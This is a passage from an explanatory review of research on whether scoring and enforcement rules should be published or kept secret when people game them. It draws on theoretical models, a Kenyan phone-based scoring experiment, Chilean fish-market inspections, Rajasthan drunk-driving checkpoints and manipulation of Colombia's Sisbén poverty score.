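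Ghalme and colleagues also estimated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They simulated applicants who could change six features, such as the loan amount and how much of their card limit they used. Keeping the scoring rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed if the rule were published failed when it was secret. These figures depend on simulated behaviour, and "qualified" means that the site's own risk score was good, so they do not show who would have repaid a loan.

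Prosper's data also include social connections, which Ghalme and colleagues used to simulate applicants learning from people up to two links away. One applicant would have got a loan with her real details, but only one of her contacts had got one, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features, and lost the loan. Another could have qualified by making changes that were worth the effort, but wrongly concluded that they weren't. Secrecy therefore did the most harm to people with few useful contacts. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers can cite gaming to justify secrecy that really serves their own interests, and that unequal errors like these can help reveal this.

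The price of opacity compares a strict rule that is published with the same rule kept secret, so a different secret rule might still do better. Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who knew exactly how people would guess could learn a suitable rule. But a designer who hides the rule usually can no longer predict how people will respond to it.

### What people believe about the rule

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), applicants share the same beliefs about which rules are likely. The designer can say nothing, reveal the rule, or truthfully narrow the possibilities, as when a technology firm tells candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees. Applicants, who are indifferent to risk, then weigh the increase in their chance of acceptance against the cost of adapting.

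In the cut-off example, suppose that applicants think every cut-off from 60 to 80 is equally likely, and the college is secretly using 70. An extra point costs 1 but raises the chance of acceptance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. No applicant raises their score, so the college turns away every qualified applicant who scores between 60 and 70. If it published the cut-off, they would all get in, so full disclosure is better than concealment.

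The same uncertainty would help a college that secretly used the true standard of 60. Applicants who think every cut-off from 50 to 70 is equally likely will not buy points either. The college then sorts everyone correctly and nobody pays anything, which is better than publishing 70. However, this works only while applicants remain that uncertain. If past results narrow the range to between 58 and 63, each extra point within it is worth 2, and everyone above 53 will buy enough to reach 63. The college then mistakenly admits everyone between 53 and 60.

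Concealment can also work because people hold false beliefs about the rule. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores run evenly from 0 to 2, only people at 1.9 or above qualify, and raising a score by a full point takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. The best published cut-off is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 finds it worth reaching, so the designer gets only 55% of decisions right. If the cut-off stays at 2 but applicants believe it is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10% probability, the designer gets every decision right. Unqualified applicants aim no higher than 1.8 and fail, while qualified ones are close enough to 2 for the last step to be worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues call this partial disclosure because the designer announces that the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2. But applicants already believed that, so the designer gains from their false belief, which might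 not last once people saw who passed.

Cohen and colleagues prove that when the rule is at least as strict as the true standard, publishing it in full minimizes wrongful rejections among all forms of disclosure. Disclosing nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure. A benefits office worried about refusing people in need would therefore have more reason to publish its rule than a body licensing surgeons. The proof applies when the designer can rank people on a single scale, such as a test score.

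### Rules that change over time

Colleges often publish last year's cut-off but not this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a designer who meets applicants one at a time and revises the rule after mistakes. Applicants don't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the past ones. Shao and colleagues then compare the largest number of mistakes the designer might make with and without disclosure. Their bounds use five quantities:

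- d, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that the best learner may have to make before finding the right rule when nobody games.
- k_out is the largest number of different sets of features that any one person can choose from, including their own.
- k_in is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same set of features.
- γ, here a number between 0 and 1, describes memory. Each past rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many past rules matter. It is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.
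- |H| is the number of rules the designer is considering.

Earlier researchers had shown that with a published rule, the worst-case number of mistakes is proportional to k_out × d. With a hidden rule, Shao and colleagues give methods that keep it, up to a constant factor, below the smaller of

d × k_in × k_out × ln(k_in × k_out) / (1 − γ)  and  |H|.

Ignoring the logarithm and constants, hiding the rule can therefore raise the guaranteed limit on mistakes by a factor of up to k_in/(1 − γ), or 50 when k_in = 5 and γ = 0.9. Shao and colleagues also prove that some problems force at least about d/(1 − γ) mistakes, or |H| if that is smaller. As γ approaches 0, other problems force at least about d × k_in × k_out. So each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but these lower bounds don't show that both can apply in full to the same problem.

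The factor k_in arises because the designer learns less from each mistake when the rule is hidden. Under a published rule, people who cannot pass have no reason to change anything, so the designer sees their real features. Under a hidden rule, three different applicants might all adopt the same features in the hope of passing. If the designer rejects one of them and later finds out that the applicant was qualified, it can't tell which of the three sets of real features that applicant started with.

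Because applicants remember the old rule, they continue to aim at it even after the designer finds the right one, and some qualified people fail as a result. If the old rule has been in use for a long time and γ is 0.9, the new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh it. If γ is 0.99, it takes 69. This is a drawback of rotation, because each change of rule can fail qualified people who have not yet adjusted.

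These results describe the worst case, in which an opponent orders the applicants to cause as many mistakes as possible. They also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that the designer doesn't randomise. Real applicants might adjust faster if they heard that the rule had changed.

### Why the models disagree about hidden rules

Ederer and colleagues find that an employer can gain by hiding which of two pay rules applies, while Ghalme and Shao and their colleagues find that hiding a rule can do considerable harm. These findings can both be right because the people in the models know different things. Ederer's workers know both pay rules and the odds of each, so they can see that dividing their effort is the safe choice. Ghalme's applicants don't know the possible rules or the odds, and have no obvious way to protect themselves.

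Applicants' attitudes to risk also affect how they respond. Those who are indifferent to risk may do nothing when they are very uncertain, as when they thought the cut-off could be anywhere from 60 to 80. A cautious applicant with a true score of 64 who guessed that the cut-off was 69 might buy seven points instead of five, and would then pass the hidden cut-off of 70. Caution would reduce the harm from guessing slightly too low, but applicants would spend more on points.

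Designers also have different aims. A college that only wants to identify its best applicants would prefer that nobody react to the rule, whereas an employer needs its workers to make an effort. But a designer who wants effort does not always do better by keeping the rule secret. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, find that a firm can gain from publishing its algorithm because this encourages people to invest in features the firm values. In some cases publication also makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate, though the people being scored are not always better off.

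Randomising can also improve accuracy when no one wants extra effort. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove that the best randomised rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate. The college could, for instance, publish a lottery in which the chance of admission rises steadily from zero at a score of 55 to certainty at 65. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth exactly the effort of gaining the point, so nobody tries to raise their score. With evenly spread scores, the college makes the wrong decision for 2.5% of applicants, compared with 10% under a published cut-off of 60. A published cut-off of 70 is more accurate still, but honest applicants must then spend effort on raising their scores.

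The lottery is hard to sustain. Since nobody has gamed the score, an applicant with a score of 62 really is qualified, and the college would rather admit them than draw lots. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that this temptation arises in many natural cases where a randomised rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. They suggest giving the designer only a noisy version of each applicant's features, so that it can't go back on its promise to randomise.

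Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, come closest to reconciling the two sets of results. In their model, the designer announces several possible rules and privately chooses one. Applicants know the list but not the odds, and are so cautious that they change their features only if doing so guarantees acceptance under every rule on the list. For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both need no extra preparation. Those who are good at only one have to learn the other, and may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Bentham's argument for unpredictable examinations relies on the same kind of caution.

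In one simulation by Hikri and Rosenfeld, the designer classified 88.4% of people correctly with a single published rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. Hikri and Rosenfeld constructed the data so that no single weighted sum of the features could separate the two groups, but several sums together could. The designer has to be vague about the weights to get this advantage. Being vague only about the cut-off cannot raise the highest attainable accuracy, because cautious people aim for the top of the range.

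In another simulation, the social burden first fell as the designer added ambiguity in the form of more possible rules, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld also simulated responses using real American employment data. When the designer built a rule for full disclosure and made the weights vague afterwards, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. When it chose the rule and the amount of vagueness together, accuracy rose and then levelled off. The drop in accuracy in the first case helps to explain the high price of opacity in Ghalme's model, where the designer also hides a rule that it built for people who could see it.

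Hikri and Rosenfeld still assume that changing features never changes a person's true quality, so their model doesn't cover an employer who wants more or better-balanced work. It also assumes that candidates are extremely cautious. A candidate who studies only algorithms and hopes for the best could still pass the firm's interview, and a designer who expected no one to take that chance would admit some of the people it meant to discourage.

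## Field experiments on disclosed rules and unpredictable checks

The mathematical models mostly assume that a designer knows how hard it is for people to change what a rule measures. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied this difficulty in a field experiment in Kenya. They estimated how readily people changed their phone use for money, used the estimates to build rules designed to resist gaming, and then paid people according to those rules. They knew of no earlier work that had tried such rules on people with a real reason to game them.

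### An app that guessed people's income

Digital lenders in Kenya use software to compute credit scores from records of how applicants use their phones. Around the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Borrowers can learn what raises a score. In one case from 2015, a man spent several months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards until he understood it, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

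Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to traits that an app inferred from their phone use. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, where 1,557 adults installed the app. It recorded more than 1,000 indicators, including calls, texts, battery level and movements. Participants got a new "challenge" every Wednesday, and Busara sent their earnings by mobile money a week later.

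In control weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few rates were negative, so people lost money by doing more of the behaviour.

The last phase resembled a real scoring system. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as having a particular trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned an ordinary rule or one designed to withstand gaming. They also randomised disclosure. Some participants learned only the trait and the prize, while others also saw the rule's weights and could use a calculator to work out what they would earn.

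Even in control weeks, phone use predicted income very weakly. Ten kinds of phone behaviour together explained 2.6% of the variance in monthly income and 2.7% of the variance in whether people scored above the median on a reasoning test. For income, that makes the typical error only about 1% smaller than if everyone got the same payment. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to observing a small sample of fairly similar people for a short time. The experiment can measure how much gaming worsens a rule, but it gives little reason to use phone records to identify poor people.

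### How easily people changed each behaviour

The researchers estimated how difficult each behaviour is to change, c, from the weeks in which they rewarded only that behaviour. They assumed that each additional change is harder than the last, so that a person paid β per action does β/c more of them. The estimates imply the following responses to a payment of 1 cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated difficulty (c) | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
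|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

These figures are rough. A simpler comparison of weeks with different payments gives about 25 extra texts sent for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. But the ordering makes sense, since texts are cheap and a call usually requires someone to answer. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

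People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average than others, so most of the variation came from something the researchers had not measured.

### The formula for the robust rule

The gaming-robust rule uses the values of α and β that minimise the average, over all participants, of

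[yᵢ − α − β′(xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β)]²

Here yᵢ is the amount that person i ought to receive, which for the income challenge rises with income up to a limit of 1,000 shillings. The fixed part of the payment is α, and β lists the rate per action for each behaviour. The mark in β′ means that the formula multiplies each behaviour by its rate and adds up the results. The list xᵢ describes how person i uses the phone when nothing depends on it, and the table Cᵢ describes how hard that person finds it to change each behaviour. The rates therefore change behaviour by Cᵢ⁻¹β. In Kenya the researchers treated each behaviour separately, which reduces this change to β/c for each one.

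An ordinary rule leaves out Cᵢ⁻¹β and is calculated as if people won't change their behaviour in response. β appears twice in the robust version because raising a rate gives a behaviour more weight and also leads people to change that behaviour. The designer doesn't know each person's gaming ability when setting the rule, so the calculation averages over random draws from the range found in the experiment.

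As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from differences in how well people can game the criteria. These differences matter most for behaviours that are easy to change, and the formula usually reduces the weight on those behaviours.

The two rules for income show the effect. Both used only three behaviours, partly so that people could read them on a small screen. The ordinary rule paid about 301 shillings, plus 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, minus 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule paid about 305 shillings, plus 0.54 for each call made, minus 0.11 for each text sent and 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening. Given the estimated difficulty of 0.035, the 0.40 deduction would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the 0.11 deduction about 3 fewer.

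A designer could instead drop every behaviour that is easy to change. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this, it made the rules harder to game but removed useful information, and sometimes left nothing that predicted the trait. They also simulated a designer who keeps re-fitting an ordinary rule to the latest data. After about four rounds, the re-fitted rule was nearly as accurate as the robust rule, but then it got worse. For the reasoning test, it eventually became less accurate than before any re-fitting.

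### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between what the app paid each person and what that person should have received. The table shows the results in US dollars for all the traits together.

| Rule | Control weeks, with nothing to gain from gaming | Reward offered, weights hidden | Reward offered, weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
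| Ordinary | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Gaming-robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11%. A lender that now keeps its ordinary rule secret would have 9.3% more error (standard error 4.2 points) if it switched to the robust rule and disclosed the weights.

Among disclosed rules, the robust one had 11% less error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, its error was 5% lower, but each disclosed rule had 90 or fewer weekly observations, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

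The estimated losses have changed between drafts. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated losses of 23% for ordinary rules and about 8% for robust ones. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), they estimated 17% and 6%. Every version favours the robust rule, but the percentages evidently depend on choices in the analysis.

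In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report the same errors as the table and caution that they chose traits partly because the ordinary and robust methods produced noticeably different rules for them. Such traits are probably easier to game than most, so a designer who chose traits for other reasons might gain less from the robust method.

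They also repeated the comparison using only people whom the app had never paid separately for any behaviour in the rule. In this group, error was no higher when the rules were disclosed. The ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, and the robust rule's was $4.41 and $4.11, so the robust rule was still better. The figures for hidden rules are imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45 for the ordinary one, so this doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. It does make the 23% loss from disclosure less certain than the robust rule's advantage.

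The model was also better at finding a good rule than at predicting how much people would game a poor one. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, where the actual error was $4.13, but $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, where the actual error was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that are easy to exploit, and that designers may not need precise measurements.

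Few organisations will run months of experiments before setting a rule, so the researchers tested a cheaper alternative. They asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for each behaviour. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulties. Even so, in simulations a disclosed income rule based on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment. For the reasoning test, the guesses made almost no difference.

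### Hidden weights in the Kenyan experiment

In this trial, the hidden ordinary rule was more accurate than either disclosed rule, and its error was only slightly larger than in control weeks. People who didn't know the weights tended to guess wrong. When they tried to look like high earners, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the ordinary rule rewarded the opposite. Those changes could be due to chance, but across all the challenges, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the weights were hidden, compared with 75.4% when participants could see them.

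In the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, where secrecy did badly, applicants could study other people's results and aimed for a cut-off that they could narrowly miss. The Kenyan participants, by contrast, had less than a week for each challenge, and their payment rose smoothly with their behaviour. The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen the weights for a trait later faced a hidden rule for it. A real lender cannot control what borrowers tell one another in this way.

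The trial also does not test the coin toss that Ederer and colleagues proposed, because workers in their proposal know the possible pay rules and the odds. Björkegren and colleagues discuss uncertainty about weights only in theory. They note that it would discourage gaming by people who dislike risk, but object that vague weights defeat a major purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are judged.

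### False answers to a census

The app in Kenya recorded calls and texts automatically, so participants had to make or avoid real ones to change what it recorded. Many welfare programmes rely on what households say they own. Björkegren and colleagues describe an experiment in Indonesia in which Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. The question led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look less wealthy.

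This did not require a published formula. People could guess from the question itself that owning a television might count against them, so hiding the weights would not have helped. Banerjee and co-authors evidently did not see this as a sign of serious distortion overall, since they titled their 2018 paper *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. A proxy-means test estimates how poor a household is from things that are easy to observe, such as its possessions. But a designer who gives weight to television ownership should either allow for how easy it is to deny or send someone to check.

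### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with Chile's national fisheries service to compare predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the fishing and sale of hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September, when the fish breeds. Fishermen are hard to monitor because they work at night from scattered villages, so the service inspected the outdoor markets where vendors sell the catch. Inspectors fined vendors caught selling hake $200, about two weeks' earnings, and confiscated the fish.

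Vendors move between markets on fixed days in groups called circuits. The experiment covered 106 circuits with 280 markets, and inspectors visited 83 of the circuits during the ban in September 2015. They came on a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine, in 39 circuits, while the researchers varied the days at random in the other 44. Separately, the researchers assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to several. The inspectors did not know about the study. To measure illegal sales, 29 trained "mystery shoppers" posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

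The inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Regular visits became less effective as vendors learned the schedule and sold hake on other days or in other markets. Unpredictable visits were more effective but required inspectors to be on call for longer.

More frequent visits were less effective than weekly ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that each visit makes vendors expect more inspections, which discourages selling, but also shows them how inspectors search. Many vendors stopped displaying hake and sold it from hiding places to customers who asked.

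Suppose, as in their simulations, that a vendor gains 1 from selling hake for a day and pays a fine of 18 if caught. Selling openly is worthwhile only if the chance of an inspection is below 1 in 18, or 5.6%. If hiding the fish costs 0.1 and avoids 70% of the fines, the vendor gains 0.9 and faces an average fine of 5.4 per inspection. Selling is then worthwhile if the chance of an inspection is below 0.9/5.4, or 16.7%. Once vendors have learned to hide the fish, the service has to inspect three times as often to stop them.

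The researchers also tried to reduce demand. The fisheries service sent letters to about 20,400 addresses in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019 version) reports that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign, which was easier to run than inspections. Lower demand makes hake less profitable to sell, which weakens the motive for cheating without requiring officials to find each new hiding place.

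### Moving police checkpoints in Rajasthan

The police in the Indian state of Rajasthan faced a similar choice when they began a campaign against drunk driving. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston worked with them to compare checkpoints that stayed on one road with ones that moved (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2019). According to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, 123 of 183 police stations in 11 districts set up checkpoints and the other 60 served as a comparison group.

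Some police stations always put their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated it at random among their three most promising roads. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week and the length of the campaign from two to three months.

Duflo and colleagues report that nighttime accidents fell by about 17% and nighttime deaths by about 25%. They give these figures for rotating checkpoints in their abstract and for all checkpoints combined in their introduction, but in both places they attribute the improvement mainly to rotation. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and the difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents. There was weaker evidence that non-fatal daytime accidents increased.

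Drunk drivers evidently learned to take routes that avoided the fixed checkpoints, which helps to explain the result. The fixed checkpoints were on the most promising roads, so they should have caught more drunk drivers than the rotating ones if nobody was avoiding them. After two weeks they caught slightly fewer, and the number fell further as the police carried out more checks. The rotating checkpoints had no such decline.

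Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the accident and arrest figures to see how quickly drivers learned. They estimated that drivers had almost no firm beliefs about checks on the most popular road and changed their minds after a single encounter with the police. Drivers initially expected the campaign to last only about three days. As checks on the most popular road increased, drunk driving fell on the second most popular road but rose on the third.

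The reduction in accidents from rotating checkpoints lasted at least 90 days after the checks stopped, and the gap between rotating and fixed checkpoints widened. One likely reason is that drivers who know where a checkpoint usually stands can easily see when it has gone.

Both trials support using unpredictable checks to enforce a rule that people already know. Vendors knew that selling hake in September was illegal, and the researchers varied the time or place of the checks, not the criteria, so the results are more relevant to Bevan and Hood's proposal for unannounced hospital inspections than to their suggestion of unpredictable weights. A vendor who can't predict a visit can avoid penalties by not selling hake, but a hospital manager who doesn't know which targets will count still has to divide limited staff among them. Neither trial shows how well managers would do that.

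### Participants with years to learn

Each Kenyan challenge lasted less than a week. The phase with complete scoring rules was planned for a few weeks and ran for about two months. The man with the 30 SIM cards needed several months to work out his lender's system. With years to adapt, borrowers might automate their texts, pay others to call them, or copy whatever had worked for friends. Behaviours that were hard to change in the experiment would then become easier to change, and a robust rule based on the old estimates would give them too much weight.

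The designer could measure the difficulty again, but this is harder once a rule is in use because the rule already affects everyone's behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues give a method for this situation, but it still requires the designer to vary the weights at random, and its results depend more heavily on the assumed model of behaviour.

Gaming can also take a form that does not show up in a short trial. When Ecuador's tax authority obtained better information on firms' revenues, firms that had to correct their figures also reported higher costs, which kept their total tax about the same. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite this case along with a scheme to monitor nurses who neglected their duties. The scheme worked at first, and would have looked like a success in a three-month trial, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

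But a short trial can also make a policy look worse than it would be in the long run. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent inspections reduce sales faster than infrequent ones at first, but do worse from about the 12th to the 24th period because vendors learn to hide fish sooner. Frequent inspections do better again once vendors under both schedules have learned to hide fish. The experiment covered only one month, so its finding that frequent visits backfire may not apply to a permanent programme.

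The best policy in Rajasthan also depends on what drivers have learned. Duflo and colleagues calculate that, given drivers' initial beliefs, the police should have run a longer campaign with about 35% of checkpoints on the most popular road, close to equal rotation among three roads. If drivers had learned the pattern from regular campaigns, the best campaign would last only 21 days and put 75% of checkpoints on that road, mainly to show drivers that a crackdown had begun. Announcing the actual campaign at the start would have had a moderate effect, but in their model an announcement to experienced drivers would stop drunk driving altogether, both during the campaign and afterwards. This agrees with Lazear's argument that announced checks can sometimes deter more than secret ones, but the prediction is based on a few months of behaviour. Evidence on longer-term learning has to come from rules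 in regular use, such as the Colombian poverty score that local officials came to know.

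## Before-and-after studies of welfare formulas, school tests and hospital targets

In the mid-1990s Colombia began using a poverty score called Sisbén to target subsidised health insurance at the households that most needed it. Local officials knew little about the formula until the government explained it to them. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) used the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities to study what happened after officials learned the formula.

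### A poverty score with a cut-off of 47

Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about each home and family. A computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into points for utilities, housing, education and demographics (which included income), then added the points to give a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the richest. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for the insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold its interviews, ran them and entered the answers.

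In the early years many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, which gave local politicians a reason to hold interviews shortly before elections. Interviews did become more frequent at those times, most clearly before the 1997 mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department (DNP) explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998 there was no clear gap between the number of families scoring just under 47 and the number scoring just over it. From 1998 far more families scored just under 47, and the gap kept growing until 2003.

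Most recorded scores matched the answers on file, so whoever lowered a score had usually changed the answers. Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They flagged about 415,000 people, 91% of whom had interview dates after 1997. Of those flagged, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their records all showed a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Camacho and Conover suspect someone higher up in local government, because neighbours copying one another's answers could hardly have produced these records.

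Camacho and Conover checked whether the jump at 47 had a cause other than manipulation. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion combinations of answers and found no break at 47, so the formula itself does not produce more scores just below that point than just above. They also found no jump when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from looking poor. Colombia had a recession in 1999, when output fell by 4.2%, and municipalities might have left their poorest areas until last, although the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady. Either could have lowered scores in general, but neither would make families cluster at exactly 47 in the year after officials learned the formula.

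The jump in the six months before an election was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A race closer by one standard deviation, or about 18 percentage points, was associated with a jump 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. Jumps were slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, though such places may differ in other ways.

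By a rough calculation, 3 million people in a country of about 40 million had their scores lowered between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The loss to society would be smaller if some of these people were poor but the formula had missed them.

While officials were learning the formula, people also came to understand that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which made a low score a more valuable favour for a politician to hand out. The study can't separate this from the effect of the release. The people who received the formula entered the data themselves and could falsify thousands of records at a desk, whereas participants in the Kenyan experiment who saw the weights still had to make real calls or send real texts.

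### A secret formula and a national database

The government began collecting data for a second version, Sisbén II, in about 2003. It wrote a new questionnaire and a new formula, and this time kept the formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities, and the planning department gathered the local records into one national database that it could monitor.

In *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) found no bunching below the cut-offs in Bogotá in 2003 or 2005. They also found no rush of interviews before the election of October 2003, when interviewers stopped work to keep the survey out of politics. These findings suggest that the mass falsification of the 1990s had ended in Bogotá.

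Households could still lie. A separate survey of living conditions in 2003 asked many of the same questions, with no benefits at stake. Bottia and colleagues found 2,160 households that had answered both surveys. Of the 351 with subsidised insurance, 21% were in a poorer category based on their Sisbén answers than on their other answers, and 4% were in a richer one. Honest mistakes should go in both directions about equally often, so the researchers treat the difference of 17 percentage points as the share of beneficiary households that got in by misreporting.

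That figure is probably too high. In the paper's table, 52 of these households moved only from level 2 to level 1, both of which qualified for the insurance. Only 18, about 5% of the beneficiaries, moved from a level that did not qualify to one that did. The matched households also differed from the rest of the city in many ways, and some answered the two surveys more than a year apart.

The pattern of the answers is still hard to explain by mistakes alone. In the matched records, 883 people had an indoor toilet recorded in the living-conditions survey but not in Sisbén, while only 93 had one recorded in Sisbén but not in the survey. An interviewer can see where a toilet is, so some may have knowingly accepted false answers. Nobody in these households knew the formula, but they could tell which answers would make them look poorer, just as Indonesian households could when a census asked about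 flat-screen televisions. Better-off households gained the most from misreporting.

The missing jump in Bogotá is also weaker evidence than it looks. An official who knows the formula can change just enough answers to bring a family down to 46. One who doesn't know it has to understate everything, and the family may end up anywhere below the cut-off. So a secret formula can remove the bunching even if officials keep falsifying answers. Bogotá's large size may also help explain the missing jump, because larger municipalities had smaller jumps under the first version.

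### How the secret leaked

Sisbén II took account of the official grade of a household's neighbourhood, and the national database soon showed that people were also asking for a lower grade on their survey form to reduce their score. Nobody checked these requests, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from CONPES, Colombia's council for economic and social policy. The government removed the neighbourhood grade from Sisbén III, which came into use in 2011.

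Municipalities could still calculate a provisional score before they sent a record to the planning department. CONPES reports that local staff and citizens learned from these scores which changes would bring a score down. They didn't need to see the formula, because they could try different answers and look at the result, as the Kenyan borrower with 30 SIM cards had done with his lender. Dissatisfied households could also request as many new surveys as they wanted. To protect the formula's secrecy, CONPES gave the weights of 27 variables in its document but labeled them only "Health 1", "Housing 4" and so on.

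The Sisbén data contained clear signs of manipulation. One family's score fell from 12 to 5.1 after it reported in January that it had moved from a house to a single room, with no other change. One type of housing made up no more than 7% of homes in national surveys but between 24% and 43% in Sisbén, depending on the area. The number of people with scores under 30, who could get into almost any national programme, grew by 13% a year up to 2015, while the number with scores from 30 to 50 shrank by 1.7% a year. Over the same period, the official poverty rate fell from 34% to 28%.

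Not all of this was gaming. The information on about 74% of the people in the database dated from 2009 to 2011, and families whose lives had improved were afraid to report it in case they lost their benefits. The formula's weights came from a 2005 census. CONPES also applied the formula to answers from the national living-conditions survey, which had no effect on anyone's benefits. Even there, the error from counting people with incomes above the poverty line as eligible rose from about 47% to 50%, so the formula would have become somewhat less accurate even if everyone had told the truth.

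### Cross-checks, and objections to the secrecy

The government approved Sisbén IV in December 2016. Its formula estimates how much a household can earn. Its designers planned a single central database so that municipalities could no longer calculate provisional scores. They also planned to check people's answers against official records and to make random, unannounced visits where records were inconsistent or someone had complained.

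*Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020) reports that the planning department arranged to use at least 34 public and private databases for these comparisons, covering health, pensions, schooling, property, taxes and credit. The department marked about 653,000 cases for verification because other records suggested that the person had a high income or had died. The municipality must then tell the person and either remove the record or arrange a new interview.

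The checks find suspicious records, but this does not show that fewer people now lie. A record may be suspicious without anyone having lied, for example when a dead person remains on the list because nobody updated it. In a press release, DNP (2023) still named manipulation, outdated information and weak checks among Sisbén's problems. According to El Cronista's *Cambia el Sisbén para siempre*, the department is now moving to a new Universal Income Registry, and about 34 million people's answers will be checked further against official records. The formula, questionnaire, database and checks all changed together between versions, so even a clear fall in manipulation would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

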